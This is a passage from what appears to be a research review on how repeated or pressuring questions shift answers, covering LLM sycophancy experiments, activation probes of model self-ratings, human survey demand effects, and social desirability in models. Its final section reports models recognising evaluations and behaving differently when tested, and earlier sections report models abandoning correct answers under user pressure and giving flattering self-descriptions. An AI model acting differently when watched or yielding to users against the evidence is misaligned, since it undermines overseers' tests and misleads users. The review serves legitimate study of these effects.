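| o1-preview, opposing advice | 81.8% | 36.2% |

Without advice, the models almost never changed their answer when the first one was left in the context. Opposing advice removed much of this stability, and nearly all of it in GPT-4o. An evaluator could therefore find GPT-4o stubborn when repeating a question neutrally and easily swayed when challenging its answer, even on the same questions.

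The models did more than copy the visible answer. In another test, Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the inserted wrong answer 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent for its own answer. This shows that the model still processed the question, but the task was so easy that it would hardly ever make a mistake. Visible answers may have more influence when the model is less certain.

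Kumaran and colleagues also compared the models with an ideal Bayesian reasoner. If a reasoner is 80 percent confident in one of two answers, and an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time picks the other, the reasoner's confidence should fall to 63 percent. An adviser who is right half the time should have no effect. But when Gemma's first answer was hidden and an adviser described as right half the time disagreed, Gemma switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above 77 percent. On average, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.6 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it by about the right amount.

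Showing Gemma its own answer also raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points, although the answer contained no new evidence. This fits the earlier finding that the effect on changes of mind disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another model. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) similarly reports that six open models were up to 26 percent more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. A model's stated confidence may not be a good way to check for this problem. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) finds that the probabilities a model assigns to its answers track correctness, while the confidence it states in words mostly reflects how ready it is to commit.

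The experiment's request without advice was not perfectly neutral, because it told the model that it could change its answer and mentioned an adviser whose answer had been blanked out. An erased answer is also unusual in a conversation, so the 35 percent for GPT-4o may not match how often two fresh conversations would disagree.

### A control that deletes one line

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, combine all three procedures in one study of eleven frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In the main task, the model reads 240 short moral stories and judges whether each narrator's action was wrong or acceptable. Huang and Zhang first asked each question 21 times in separate conversations to estimate how often the model gives each verdict. They then replayed the question with a committed answer, a remark from the user and a request for a final verdict. The control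 deletes only the user's remark, so the difference between the two replays measures its effect. The study includes about 760,000 replays across this task and a second one on arithmetic.

The control by itself shows how firmly an answer holds when nobody objects. For this test, Huang and Zhang inserted the verdict that the model gives less often, using stories on which it had given both verdicts. A memoryless redraw, which ignores the first answer, would switch back to the usual verdict 79 percent of the time. The actual rates, pooled over nine models, were much lower:

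| Text in place of the first answer | Switches when asked again | Share of the memoryless rate |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | 42% | 0.53 |
| Verdict with a rationale | 31% | 0.40 |
| Verdict with a rationale twice as long | 29% | 0.37 |
| The model's own less common answer | 33% | 0.42 |

A model that repeated the inserted verdict 47 percent of the time and otherwise answered afresh would produce the 0.53 in the first row. When the verdict came with a rationale, the model would have to repeat it 60 to 63 percent of the time to match the results. These figures come from stories on which the model was at least somewhat divided. Over all 240 stories, the switching rate was 75 to 88 percent of the memoryless rate, presumably because an inserted verdict influences a model less when the model would almost never give that verdict on its own.

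The request for a final verdict begins "To settle it one way or the other", which may suggest that the matter is still open. Both replays use this wording, so it can't explain the difference between them, but it may have raised the switching rates in the table.

Rationales gave much less protection against a user who disagreed. When the inserted verdict was the model's usual one, adding a rationale reduced the effect of an opposing opinion by only 3 percentage points on average, and by 6 points among the five models that the opinion moved most when the verdict had no rationale. Huang and Zhang also tried filler text of the same length in some models. It claimed careful thought but gave no argument, and it worked almost as well as a rationale. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from the length and form of the text rather than its reasons.

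### When the user disagrees

User remarks changed the model's verdicts much more on questions where it was already undecided. The remark "I've thought about it and I'm fairly confident this was wrong" (or "acceptable", if the model had said "wrong") moved verdicts about 40 percentage points more on these questions than on questions where all 21 initial answers had agreed. For "I don't think your answer is right", the difference was about 37 points.

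This doesn't necessarily mean the remark influences an undecided model more strongly. As with the saturated models described earlier, the same influence changes answers less when the model starts out nearly certain. For example, dividing the odds of keeping a verdict by 20 would lower a 50 percent chance by 45 percentage points but a 99 percent chance by only 16.

Questions on which the model seemed certain accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models that users' opinions moved most, because there were so many of these questions. In one story, somebody pours water on an open wound to remove bacteria. Claude Sonnet 5 called this acceptable all 21 times and again in the control, but switched to "wrong" when the user was fairly confident that it was wrong.

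A model that gives in to opinions does not necessarily give in to challenges. The table shows four models' average changes, in percentage points above the control:

| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User says the answer isn't right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Rankings of ten models under different opinions correlated at 0.82 on average, and rankings under different challenges at 0.88. The average correlation between rankings under an opinion and rankings under a challenge was −0.01. This separation appeared again with 80 new stories and reworded remarks. It was weaker when the models had to answer yes or no, with the correlation between opinion and challenge rankings rising to between 0.34 and 0.65, depending on how Huang and Zhang counted the answers. A single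 score for how easily a model gives in would therefore hide a difference between opinions and challenges that affects which model looks better.

"Are you sure?" was among the weakest remarks, changing verdicts by only 2 or 3 points on average, as did each of two insults. Opposing opinions changed them by 12 or 13 points. In a 2023 experiment by Philippe Laban and colleagues, which Gupta and colleagues cite, the same question changed 46 percent of answers across ten models. Newer models may be steadier, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the tasks were different and the older figure includes changes that a neutral repeat would also have produced.

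The doubt expressed by "are you sure?" may still change answers where a plain opinion does not. GPT-6 Astra changed its first verdict only twice in 24,000 replays, both times after "are you sure?" When the replay started from one of the model's own less common answers, the question produced 12 changes, while the control, the opinions and a supportive remark produced one change in 1,100 replays. These numbers are too small to establish a difference, but we would expect them if the question prompts the model to check a doubtful answer.

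In nine of the ten models, less common initial answers moved back toward the usual verdict almost regardless of what the user said. An evaluator who collected unusual answers and then challenged them could mistake this return for deference to the user. Campbell and Stanley described the same mistake with pupils selected for low test scores.

A model that gives in to a user may be correcting a mistake, so counting every changed answer as a failure would be misleading. In the arithmetic task, the model tracks two changing numbers through many rounds, so each answer is either right or wrong. When the user said its answer wasn't right, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers 65 percentage points more often than right ones. It had usually redone the calculation. For four of the six polite remarks that disagreed with it, it showed its work in 70 to 91 percent of replies, compared with 15 percent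 in the control. When given an opposing opinion, Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers about 16 points more often than wrong ones, mostly without showing any work.

### Nine follow-ups in a row

One challenge may have little effect, but users can keep asking. He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, gave models multiple-choice questions and then sent the same follow-up nine times. The follow-up was "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong". They described the results with a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. Here the two states are a right answer and a wrong answer, and the chain needs only two rates: how often right answers become wrong and how often wrong answers become right. If both rates stay constant, accuracy approaches

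long-run accuracy = wrong-to-right rate / (wrong-to-right rate + right-to-wrong rate).

Suppose a model starts with 40 percent of its answers right. At each follow-up, 10 percent of its right answers become wrong and 5 percent of its wrong answers become right. Accuracy falls to 39 percent after one follow-up and 35 percent after nine, then settles at 33 percent. A model that started at 10 percent would rise toward the same level. On a very hard exam, GPT-4.1 nano's accuracy did rise, from about 10 to 12 percent.

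The headline result is that Gemini 1.5 Flash's long-run accuracy on mathematics problems was about 8 percentage points below its first-turn accuracy. This is an average over six conditions, none of which used a neutral repeat. In three of them, the researchers sent only the follow-up, and the average fall was 12 points. In the other three, they added a reworded version of the question, and the fall was 4 points. These are the figures for the follow-ups alone:

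| Follow-up | First answer right | Lowest accuracy observed | Predicted long-run accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Think again" | 40.7% | 30.1% | 31.3% |
| "Are you sure?" | 41.4% | 36.4% | 25.8% |
| "You are wrong" | 41.0% | 29.1% | 29.9% |

"Are you sure?" caused the smallest observed fall in accuracy but has the largest predicted one. The 25.8 percent figure is extrapolated far beyond the experiment's ten turns. If few answers change at each turn, both rates are small, and a slight error in either can greatly alter their ratio. He and colleagues did not calculate error bars, so it is hard to tell how reliable the prediction is. The chain also applies the same rates to every question, although Huang and Zhang's results suggest that answers to some questions are much more likely to change than others. The chain can therefore predict average accuracy well and still be wrong about which answers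 will change.

As a check, the researchers repeated 500 of the problems nine times without any follow-up. Gemini's accuracy varied by only 0.2 to 2.8 points, so the wording of the follow-ups probably caused most of the decline. Individual answers may still have changed, because switches from right to wrong and from wrong to right can cancel out.

Gemini 1.5 Flash and the other models in the study are now old, and they did not all decline equally. With reworded questions, GPT-4o's predicted long-run loss was 2.5 to 6.3 points on a general knowledge test, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's was 13 to 35 points on the mathematics problems. Huang and Zhang tested much newer models and found that "are you sure?" had a small effect, but they used only one remark per conversation, so we can't infer the effect of asking nine times.

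Pressure also doesn't necessarily keep building with each repetition. In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that repeat the same claim about the answer many times. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the model's prediction settles at a limit that depends on the question. A model processes earlier text partly by taking weighted averages over it, and more copies of the same sentence eventually stop changing the average. In their experiments, some predictions changed almost immediately, some changed only after many repetitions, and others never did. The proof covers one long prompt with an unlimited context, whereas a conversation also includes the model's own replies, which can differ from turn to turn.

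### Five turns of argument

In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) tested conversations closer to ordinary arguments. They gave 13 assistants 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese, from abortion to the shape of the Earth. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, played the user for five turns. In some conversations it asked for the assistant's opinion with growing insistence, and in others it debated the topic without asking. The simulated user agreed with the claim under discussion, disagreed with it or was undecided. A third model judged whether each reply agreed with the claim, disagreed, stayed neutral or refused to engage.

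In a sample of 289 conversations, only 31.5 percent had the same verdict in all five turns. In 49 percent of all the conversations, the assistant began with a neutral reply or a refusal and ended by taking a side. Many of these assistants may have had a leaning from the start and revealed it only when pressed, so a changed verdict does not necessarily mean that the assistant changed its mind. Even the undecided user demanded that the assistant pick a side, so the sample had no group of conversations in which the question was repeated neutrally.

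The figure also includes random variation. When Nogueira and colleagues ran 148 conversations twice with identical settings, the final verdicts matched 79 percent of the time. Two runs would match this often if an assistant gave its usual verdict 88 percent of the time and a single alternative otherwise. Five independent runs would then all match only about 53 percent of the time, even without any repetition or pressure. This comparison is rough because some topics produce much more stable verdicts than others, and because earlier replies in a conversation can keep later ones from changing.

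The direction of the changes is better evidence of pressure. When the user took a side, 44 percent of conversations began with a verdict that didn't match the user's view and ended with one that did. When the user kept asking for an opinion, the share of verdicts matching the user's side rose from 22 percent in the first turn to 71 percent in the fifth. Random variation would not consistently favour the user's side. But these users also gave arguments, and a good argument can be a legitimate reason to change an answer. Conversations in which the user insisted just as much but gave no reasons would be needed to separate the effect of the arguments from that of the insistence.

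## Questions that disturb the state they ask about

Researchers who have only a person's answers can't tell what state she was in before anyone asked. Emotions are a partial exception because they affect the brain and heart, which researchers can monitor without mentioning feelings. Researchers can then ask some people how they feel and others about something else, and compare the two groups' measurements.

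*Putting Feelings Into Words* (Lieberman, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2007) reports a brain-imaging experiment in which 30 people saw photographs of faces, most of them frightened or angry. In some rounds, they chose the word that matched the emotion, such as "scared" or "angry", and in others they chose a name that matched the person's gender. The amygdala, a brain region that responds to emotional images, was less active when they chose emotion words than when they chose names, though the difference only just reached statistical significance. Choosing a label can't by itself explain the difference, because both tasks involved one face and two words.

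These people were labelling somebody else's emotion, but similar effects occur when people label their own. *Cognitive strategies to regulate emotions*, a review, describes a study in which people had less amygdala activity when they rated their feelings while looking at unpleasant pictures. In *Affect labeling*, Levy-Gigi and Shamay-Tsoory (2022) found that people's distress fell when they chose a word for their own feeling, whether they chose it while looking at the picture, immediately afterwards or ten seconds later.

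But reporting a feeling doesn't always calm people. Kassam and Mendes (2013), in *The Effects of Measuring Emotion*, analysed data from 102 people who counted backwards from large numbers in steps of seven or thirteen. An evaluator criticised some in an annoyed tone, to make them angry, and others in a warm tone, to make them ashamed. A control group worked alone. Before and after the task, half the participants rated their emotions and responded to statements such as "I am losing my temper", while the other half answered questions about their technology use. Kassam and Mendes then measured everyone's circulation during a neutral memory task.

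In the anger condition, cardiac output (the amount of blood the heart pumps per minute) rose about five times as much in people who answered the technology questions as in those who reported their feelings. Resistance in the blood vessels fell in the technology group but rose in the reporting group, as it typically does when someone feels threatened. Reporting did not significantly change either measure in the shame or control conditions. Kassam and Mendes suspect that reporting made angry people dwell on their anger, but they did not test this. The anger condition included only 35 people. Observers who watched silent videos of the participants saw no sign that reporting changed how angry they looked.

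### Reading a model's state

In a language model, activations can take the place of these bodily measurements. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tested eight open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with about 1 billion to 27 billion weights. Gemini 2.5 Flash played the user in 100 ten-turn conversations with each model, on topics such as moving house and buying a used car. At every turn, the researchers copied the conversation, asked the model in the copy to rate its wellbeing, interest, focus or impulsivity from 0 to 9, and then discarded the copy. The most probable digit hardly varied, so they averaged the ten digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it.

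They compared the ratings with linear probes. A linear probe is a direction in a model's activations, fitted to separate two states and used to read how far the model is in either. To build the one for wellbeing, the researchers had each model answer 20 neutral questions, such as what photosynthesis is, once under instructions to be happy and once under instructions to be sad. They then calculated

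probe direction ∝ (average activations when happy − average activations when sad) / variance of the activations.

Dividing by the variance keeps a few highly variable activations from dominating the probe score. The score is higher when the model's activations lie further toward the happy end. Because the training examples differ in how the model was told to behave, the score measures something like a happy manner, whether or not the model feels anything.

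Martorell and Bianchi checked the probes in two main ways. First, they steered the models by adding a multiple of the probe direction to the activations while the model wrote. They steered one reply toward each end of the scale and asked another model which sounded happier, or more interested, focused or impulsive. It picked the intended reply 63 to 97 percent of the time, depending on the model and state, where chance is 50 percent. Second, they told the models, in the middle of ordinary conversations, to reply as happily or as sadly as possible, then removed the instruction and read the probe on the reply. The scores differed in the right direction for all 32 combinations of model and state, and significantly for 31.

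### Comparing the question with an ordinary turn

Suppose a model has just advised a user on what to throw away before moving house. In the real conversation, the user next asks about sentimental items. In the copy, the user asks the model to rate how happy it is. Martorell and Bianchi read the probe in both versions at the token where the model's next reply begins. The conversation up to the user's message is identical, and so is the position of the reading, so any difference must come from that message. Comparing the copy with the model's previous reply would also have captured the effect of receiving any new message at all. They calculated

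displacement = (average score after the rating question − average score at the next ordinary turn) / standard deviation at the next ordinary turn.

The median absolute displacement was 3.1 standard deviations. Asking the model to rate the length of its last response had nearly the same effect as asking about its state. The table shows averages over the eight models, along with the changes in ratings and probe scores between the first and tenth turns.

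| State | Displacement after asking about it | Displacement after asking about length | Change in rating, turns 1 to 10 | Change in probe score, turns 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | −2.8 | −2.9 | +0.70 points | −0.63 SD |
| Interest | −5.3 | −5.2 | +0.86 points | −0.51 SD |
| Focus | −1.1 | −1.4 | +0.46 points | −0.33 SD |
| Impulsivity | +3.0 | +2.7 | +0.30 points | +0.64 SD |

The question also removed most of the differences between conversations. Scores after it were typically a fifth as spread out as those at an ordinary turn. Scores at successive ordinary turns had a correlation of 0.41 to 0.58, depending on the state, while scores after the question had a correlation of at most 0.17 with those at the next ordinary turn.

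The ratings matched the model's state after the question better than its state before it. The rating rose significantly with the probe score from before the question in 13 of the 32 combinations of model and state, and in these the score explained an average of 2.0 percent of the rating's variance within conversations. With the score from after the question, the rating rose significantly in 19 combinations, and the score explained an average of 13.6 percent. Across all 32 combinations, the averages were 1.0 percent before the question and 8.4 percent after it. Asking how the model had felt while writing its previous reply hardly strengthened the link with the earlier state.

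### Has the state changed, or only the reading?

A shift in the probe score shows that the activations changed, but not that the model became less happy. The question about length rules out the subject of the question as the main cause of the shift. It doesn't rule out the form of the answer, because all of Martorell and Bianchi's questions required a single digit with no explanation. The interest probe is especially open to this objection, because the instructions for sounding bored included keeping responses minimal. A single digit is about as minimal as a response can be, and the interest score shifted more than any other, toward boredom.

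Some earlier probes have responded to a prompt's format instead of the property they were meant to detect. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe to distinguish tests from ordinary use in a Llama model with 8 billion weights. When Devbunova rewrote ordinary requests in the format of a benchmark, the probe classified 94.5 percent of them as tests. This error rate fell to 7.2 percent when the training examples included tests and ordinary requests in both formats. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes a similar problem with probes for types of reasoning. To check whether format explains the displacement, researchers could ask an unrelated question that also requires a bare number, such as how many days there are in March. If the wellbeing score fell just as far, we would learn little from the fall about ratings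 or feelings.

Format is a less likely explanation for the weak link before the question, because Martorell and Bianchi read that score from ordinary replies, similar to the ones they had tested the probes on. Noise in the probe would weaken the link, but probably not enough to matter. If half the variation in the score were noise, the corrected figure would be 4 percent instead of 2. The stronger link after the question is harder to interpret, because the model is then about to write the digit and the probe may partly be picking up the coming answer.

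The results also depend on the choice of analysis. An earlier version of the paper, based on 40 conversations with the 3-billion-parameter Llama, reported rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.76 between the ratings and the probe scores taken before the question. Those correlations pooled all turns and conversations, so they included shared trends and differences between topics. The later analysis removes both, covers eight models and uses more conversations, so it deserves more weight. But the two analyses differ enough that replication by another group would be valuable.

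The opposite trends in ratings and probe scores also need some caution. Much of the fall in the probe scores happened between the first two turns. From the second turn to the tenth, the wellbeing score fell by only 0.17 standard deviations, and the fall in the focus score was no longer significant. A direction's meaning can also change during a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information a model represents as factual at the start can look non-factual by the end, and vice versa. Martorell and Bianchi found that their probes still separated the two ends of each state after the first turn, so this is a less likely explanation for their trends.

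### Do the ratings use the state at all?

Steering experiments give some evidence that a model's ratings of its own state reflect that state. When Martorell and Bianchi steered a model throughout the conversation, the question and the answer, its rating moved significantly in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations and in the opposite direction in two. Switching from moderate steering toward sadness to equally strong steering toward happiness raised the happiness rating by an average of 2.1 points, while the other ratings changed by about one point.

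But in the 3-billion-weight Llama, the effect of steering depended heavily on its timing. Steering only before the question changed the happiness rating by −0.01 points, although it moved the earlier probe score far outside its normal range. Steering from the question onward changed the rating by 0.47 points. Focus was the exception, as steering only before the question changed its rating by 0.81 points, compared with 1.86 points for steering from the question onward. The experiment may understate the influence of the earlier state because it kept the words of the conversation the same. A model in a happy state would normally write more cheerfully, and it could later base its rating on those words.

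The ratings also weren't specific to the state being rated. The matching probe was the one most strongly linked to the rating in 9 of the 32 combinations, compared with 8 expected by chance. In the same Llama model, the focus rating was strongly linked to the wellbeing probe but barely linked to the focus probe. Models that rated themselves happier at a given point also tended to rate the user happier, so the ratings may partly reflect the general tone of the conversation.

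All of this evidence comes from models much smaller than those at the frontier. Within the range that Martorell and Bianchi tested, larger models' ratings were not more strongly linked to their earlier state. The displacement shrank by 0.28 standard deviations per doubling of size in the Llama family and 0.11 in the Gemma family. If those trends continued for ten more doublings, the displacement would almost vanish in Llama but remain at about 2 standard deviations in Gemma, so the trends are a poor guide to frontier models. Larger models may also have other abilities. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* found that some models can sometimes notice and name a concept that researchers have inserted into their activations, and that models have some ability to recall earlier internal states. It is therefore risky to assume that every model's self-reports are as uninformative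 as those of the small ones, though noticing an inserted concept is different from accurately rating a state that arises in conversation.

### Self-reports and model welfare

The result matters for welfare assessments, in which researchers try to find out whether a model has experiences or interests that deserve moral concern. Martorell and Bianchi wrote partly in response to Ethan Perez and Robert Long, who proposed in 2023 that such assessments should check self-reports against internal measures. In these experiments, ratings rose by about 0.7 while the wellbeing score fell. An assessor who asked a model to rate its happiness after each stage of a long task, and saw the rating climb from 5.3 to 6.0, therefore could not conclude from the rise alone that the model was content with the work.

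Asking in a discarded copy of the conversation keeps the question out of later turns, but the model still gives its rating after reading the question, which may have changed the state being rated. An assessor could instead read a probe during ordinary turns without asking anything. This avoids disturbing the model, but the probe needs its own validation, and a probe trained on instructions to act happy or sad may only measure how the model writes. If the probe and the rating disagree, the probe isn't necessarily right about the model's welfare. Agreement would be more informative if the probe was read before the question and the rating followed the probe for the same state more closely than probes for other states.

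### Would beliefs behave the same way?

Martorell and Bianchi did not test factual or political beliefs, but the shift in the probe score may well occur with those too, since even a question about response length caused it. A researcher who reads a probe for political leaning just after asking the model for a number could therefore get a different score from one who reads it during an ordinary reply.

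The weak link with the earlier state seems less likely to carry over to facts. A model discussing houseplants need not represent the capital of Australia until someone asks. It can then retrieve the answer from its weights, so a low probe score beforehand would not show that the answer was unreliable. Confidence in an answer also seems to work differently from the affective ratings. Martorell and Bianchi cite research showing that a model forms a representation of its confidence while answering and keeps it until someone asks. In another study they cite, asking for a confidence rating in the same prompt as a multiple-choice question barely changed the answer probabilities of instruction-tuned models.

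Asking a model for its political stance may create a stance or change an existing one. If nobody has mentioned immigration, the model may have no position until it is asked and construct one then, much as Zaller and Feldman think people do. After eight turns on the subject, its activations may already represent a position, which a request for a rating could change. To test this, researchers could train a probe for that stance on replies in several formats, then read the probe after a rating question, after an unrelated question that requires a number, and at the next ordinary turn.

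## When a run of questions reveals its purpose

Suppose a man reports in a health survey that he had twelve drinks last week. The next questions are about whether he has ever missed work after drinking, whether his family worries about him and whether he has tried to cut down. When the question about last week comes up again, he says eight. He has worked out that the survey is about problem drinking, and he doesn't want to look like a problem drinker. His belief about how much he drank hasn't changed, and he clearly isn't trying to match his first answer.

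*On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) uses the term "demand characteristics" for all the cues that convey an experiment's hypothesis to participants, including campus rumours, the laboratory and the procedure itself. Orne remarked that if an experimenter gives the same test before and after a treatment, even the dullest student will realise that the experimenter is looking for a change.

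Orne thought that most people want to be "good subjects" who help the experiment succeed. In one informal trial, an experimenter gave people 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do on each, and said he would return eventually. They were still working five and a half hours later, when the experimenter gave up. Orne's informal trials had only three or four people per group, and they show obedience rather than a willingness to misreport an opinion. In another of his studies, a predicted effect appeared only in people who could state the hypothesis. This is more relevant, but experiencing the effect may also have made the hypothesis easier to guess.

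### How far people go to please

Corneille and Lush (2023) distinguish awareness of the hypothesis from the motivation to comply with it, because a respondent who guesses the hypothesis may not care whether the study succeeds.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five well-known experiments in surveys of more than 12,000 people and told a random subset the hypothesis in advance. Of the people who weren't told, 33 percent picked the right hypothesis from a list of six or seven, about twice the rate expected by chance. Telling people the hypothesis made correct guesses more common but did not increase the treatment effects.

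Some people were also offered 25 cents if their answers supported the hypothesis. Among workers on Mechanical Turk, an online labour marketplace, the offer increased the treatment effect by 14 percentage points in one experiment and about 5 in another. It had no detectable effect in two samples from a survey company. So at least some people can produce the result a researcher wants, but they don't seem inclined to do so without being paid.

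Inattention may explain part of this, since many respondents could not identify the hypothesis even after reading it. According to the blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019), Sood thinks inattention is why demand effects don't appear. If so, the result is less reassuring for studies with attentive respondents, such as face-to-face interviews.

Mummolo and Peterson also checked whether people who guess hypotheses on their own inflate ordinary results. People who had guessed the purpose of one experiment showed a treatment effect 6 points larger than other participants did in the next, but the difference was not significant. These people made up 38 percent of the sample, so if demand caused the whole difference, it would inflate the average effect by 2 to 3 points. They treat this as a conservative estimate. However, the standard error of the difference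 was 4 points, so the data are compatible with inflation of about 5 points.

de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, took a different approach. Some participants read that the researchers expected them to give, work or invest more than they normally would, and others read that the researchers expected them to do so less than normal. If ordinary cues are weaker than these statements, people's natural behaviour should lie somewhere between the two groups' averages. Across 11 standard tasks, the gap between the groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations.

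When the researchers instead told participants they would "do us a favor" by doing more, or by doing less, the gap averaged 0.6 and reached 1.06 in one task. de Quidt and colleagues consider this wording far stronger than the cues in a typical study. But even a gap of 0.13 could matter in some experiments. If the treated group felt pushed upward and the control group downward, a treatment with no effect could appear to have an effect of 0.13, more than half the size of a true effect of 0.2.

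The method also depends on explicit cues being stronger than subtle ones, which Orne doubted. He suspected that cues work best when they convey the purpose without being obvious, because people who know what the researcher wants may overcorrect in trying to be honest. De Quidt and colleagues found that people on average moved in the requested direction, which is evidence against explicit cues completely reversing the effect. But a subtle cue could still move people further than an explicit one.

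*How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that demand effects are probably limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with them. This seems right for experiments that ask once. The evidence is less direct for repeated questions, which give people the cue Orne described. If people responded to that cue by helping the researcher, asking before and after a treatment should make the treatment look stronger. McDonald and Hanmer found this with policy arguments, but Jordan and colleagues found the opposite in most of their comparisons. A desire to help is therefore unlikely to be the main influence in most survey experiments.

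### Candour and flattery in panels

The man in the drinking survey showed social desirability bias, which means shifting answers toward what seems admirable, whether or not that confirms the researcher's hypothesis. Repeated interviews could reduce this bias if, as Pew suggests, people become more honest as they come to trust the researchers. But admitting to something shameful may make people uncomfortable enough to deny it in the next interview, as some studies of adolescents' drug use have found.

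Burgard, Bosnjak and Wedderhoff (2020), in *Conditioning Effects in Panel Studies*, pooled 154 comparisons of experienced and new respondents' answers to sensitive questions, drawn from 19 reports. Experienced respondents gave slightly less flattering answers overall, but this difference was very small and not significant, as were the separate differences for attitudes and behaviour. The results did not support the researchers' predictions that experienced respondents would be more candid about attitudes and less candid about behaviour.

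A few of the reports found medium to strong effects, but some were toward candour and others toward flattery, so they partly cancel out in the near-zero average. The evidence on attitudes is also limited, with 38 comparisons from seven studies.

The number of earlier interviews made no difference either, but in about half of the comparisons people had done only one earlier interview. Effects tended to be smaller when the gap between interviews was longer. However, Burgard and colleagues tested this using the absolute size of each difference, which random noise inflates, especially in small samples. If the studies with long gaps also had larger samples, their effects would look smaller even if the influence of earlier interviews had not faded.

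### More questions, a more agreeable model

In 2024, a study of language models found a much larger effect. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits. They divided it into batches of 1 to 20 items and put each batch in a new conversation, so the model never saw its answers to earlier batches. These are GPT-4's average scores on a scale from 1 to 5:

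| Trait | One item at a time | Twenty items at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 |

All five scores moved in the direction most people consider desirable. The average change was 1.2 standard deviations of human scores, enough to move a person from the median to about the 88th percentile. The change between one-item and ten-item batches ranged from 0.18 standard deviations in Llama 2 to 1.06 in GPT-4.

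A growing tendency to agree with statements explains only part of this. GPT-4's scores changed by 1.15 standard deviations when Salecha and colleagues worded every item so that agreeing meant having more of the trait, and by 0.54 when they reversed every item. If the tendency to agree raises the first figure as much as it lowers the second, their average of about 0.85 is the part it can't explain.

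Salecha and colleagues think the models infer that someone is evaluating them. After five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could tell more than 90 percent of the time that the items came from a personality survey. More tellingly, giving GPT-4 a single item and announcing a Big Five survey shifted its scores about as much as giving it five items at once, even though with a single item it had no earlier answer to be consistent with.

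The scores for larger batches are harder to interpret. A model that answers 20 items writes 20 numbers in order, so every answer after the first can be influenced by the earlier answers as well as by the other questions, which reveal the purpose. Researchers could isolate the effect of the other questions by comparing the first answer in each batch with the answer to the same item asked alone, since neither follows an earlier answer.

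It is also unclear which scores are distorted. GPT-4's scores for single items are all fairly close to 3, the middle of the scale. If the model often chose the neutral option when asked a single personality question without context, the larger batches may have elicited a flattering self-description that it already tended to give, rather than causing it to exaggerate.

These models are now old, and later studies have examined social desirability in other ways. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, gave nine models personas with known personalities and told them to answer either honestly or in a way that would make them look good. On ordinary rating scales, answers under the two instructions consistently differed by a large amount. The differences were much smaller when the models had to choose between two equally desirable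 statements. This shows that models can present themselves favorably when told to, but the study did not measure how often they do so unprompted.

In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025), GPT-4.1-mini played respondents in a 2020 American election survey and favoured the socially desirable option more than real respondents did on most questions. Some of this may be saturation, since the model chose the same option nearly every time on some questions. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that models describe themselves as less prone to harmful behaviour than AI agents in general. Social desirability bias therefore persists in models, but these results don't show whether adding questions still increases it.

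### Does recognising a test change the answer?

Recent models show many signs of recognising tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews OpenAI's system card, which describes how the company tested these models. One of the card's main findings is that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. According to remio's *Claude Mythos Suspected It Was Being Tested in 29% of Sessions*, Anthropic found internal evidence of such awareness in about 29 percent of transcripts from its main behavioural tests of Claude Mythos Preview, including some in which the model wrote nothing about it.

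*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting results on how much this recognition changes what models do. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that stating an awareness of being tested had little effect on how open-weight reasoning models behaved, while Aranguri and Bloom found that it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety benchmark. In another experiment, training models on documents about how evaluations work improved their safety scores even though the models never mentioned being tested.

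Those studies mostly concern conduct. *Value Leakage* (2026) comes closer to stated beliefs, because it examines how models' own values bias their answers. In one task, the researchers began every prompt by saying that it was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour, which greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models they tried. An evaluator could therefore get fairly neutral answers from a model in an obvious test while ordinary users get more biased ones.

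However, announcing a test is a much stronger cue than asking a few questions in a row. The announcement may also have made the models answer more carefully, regardless of who they believed was asking. In the same study, answers were also less biased when a model mentioned a test unprompted, but few models did this often enough to analyse.

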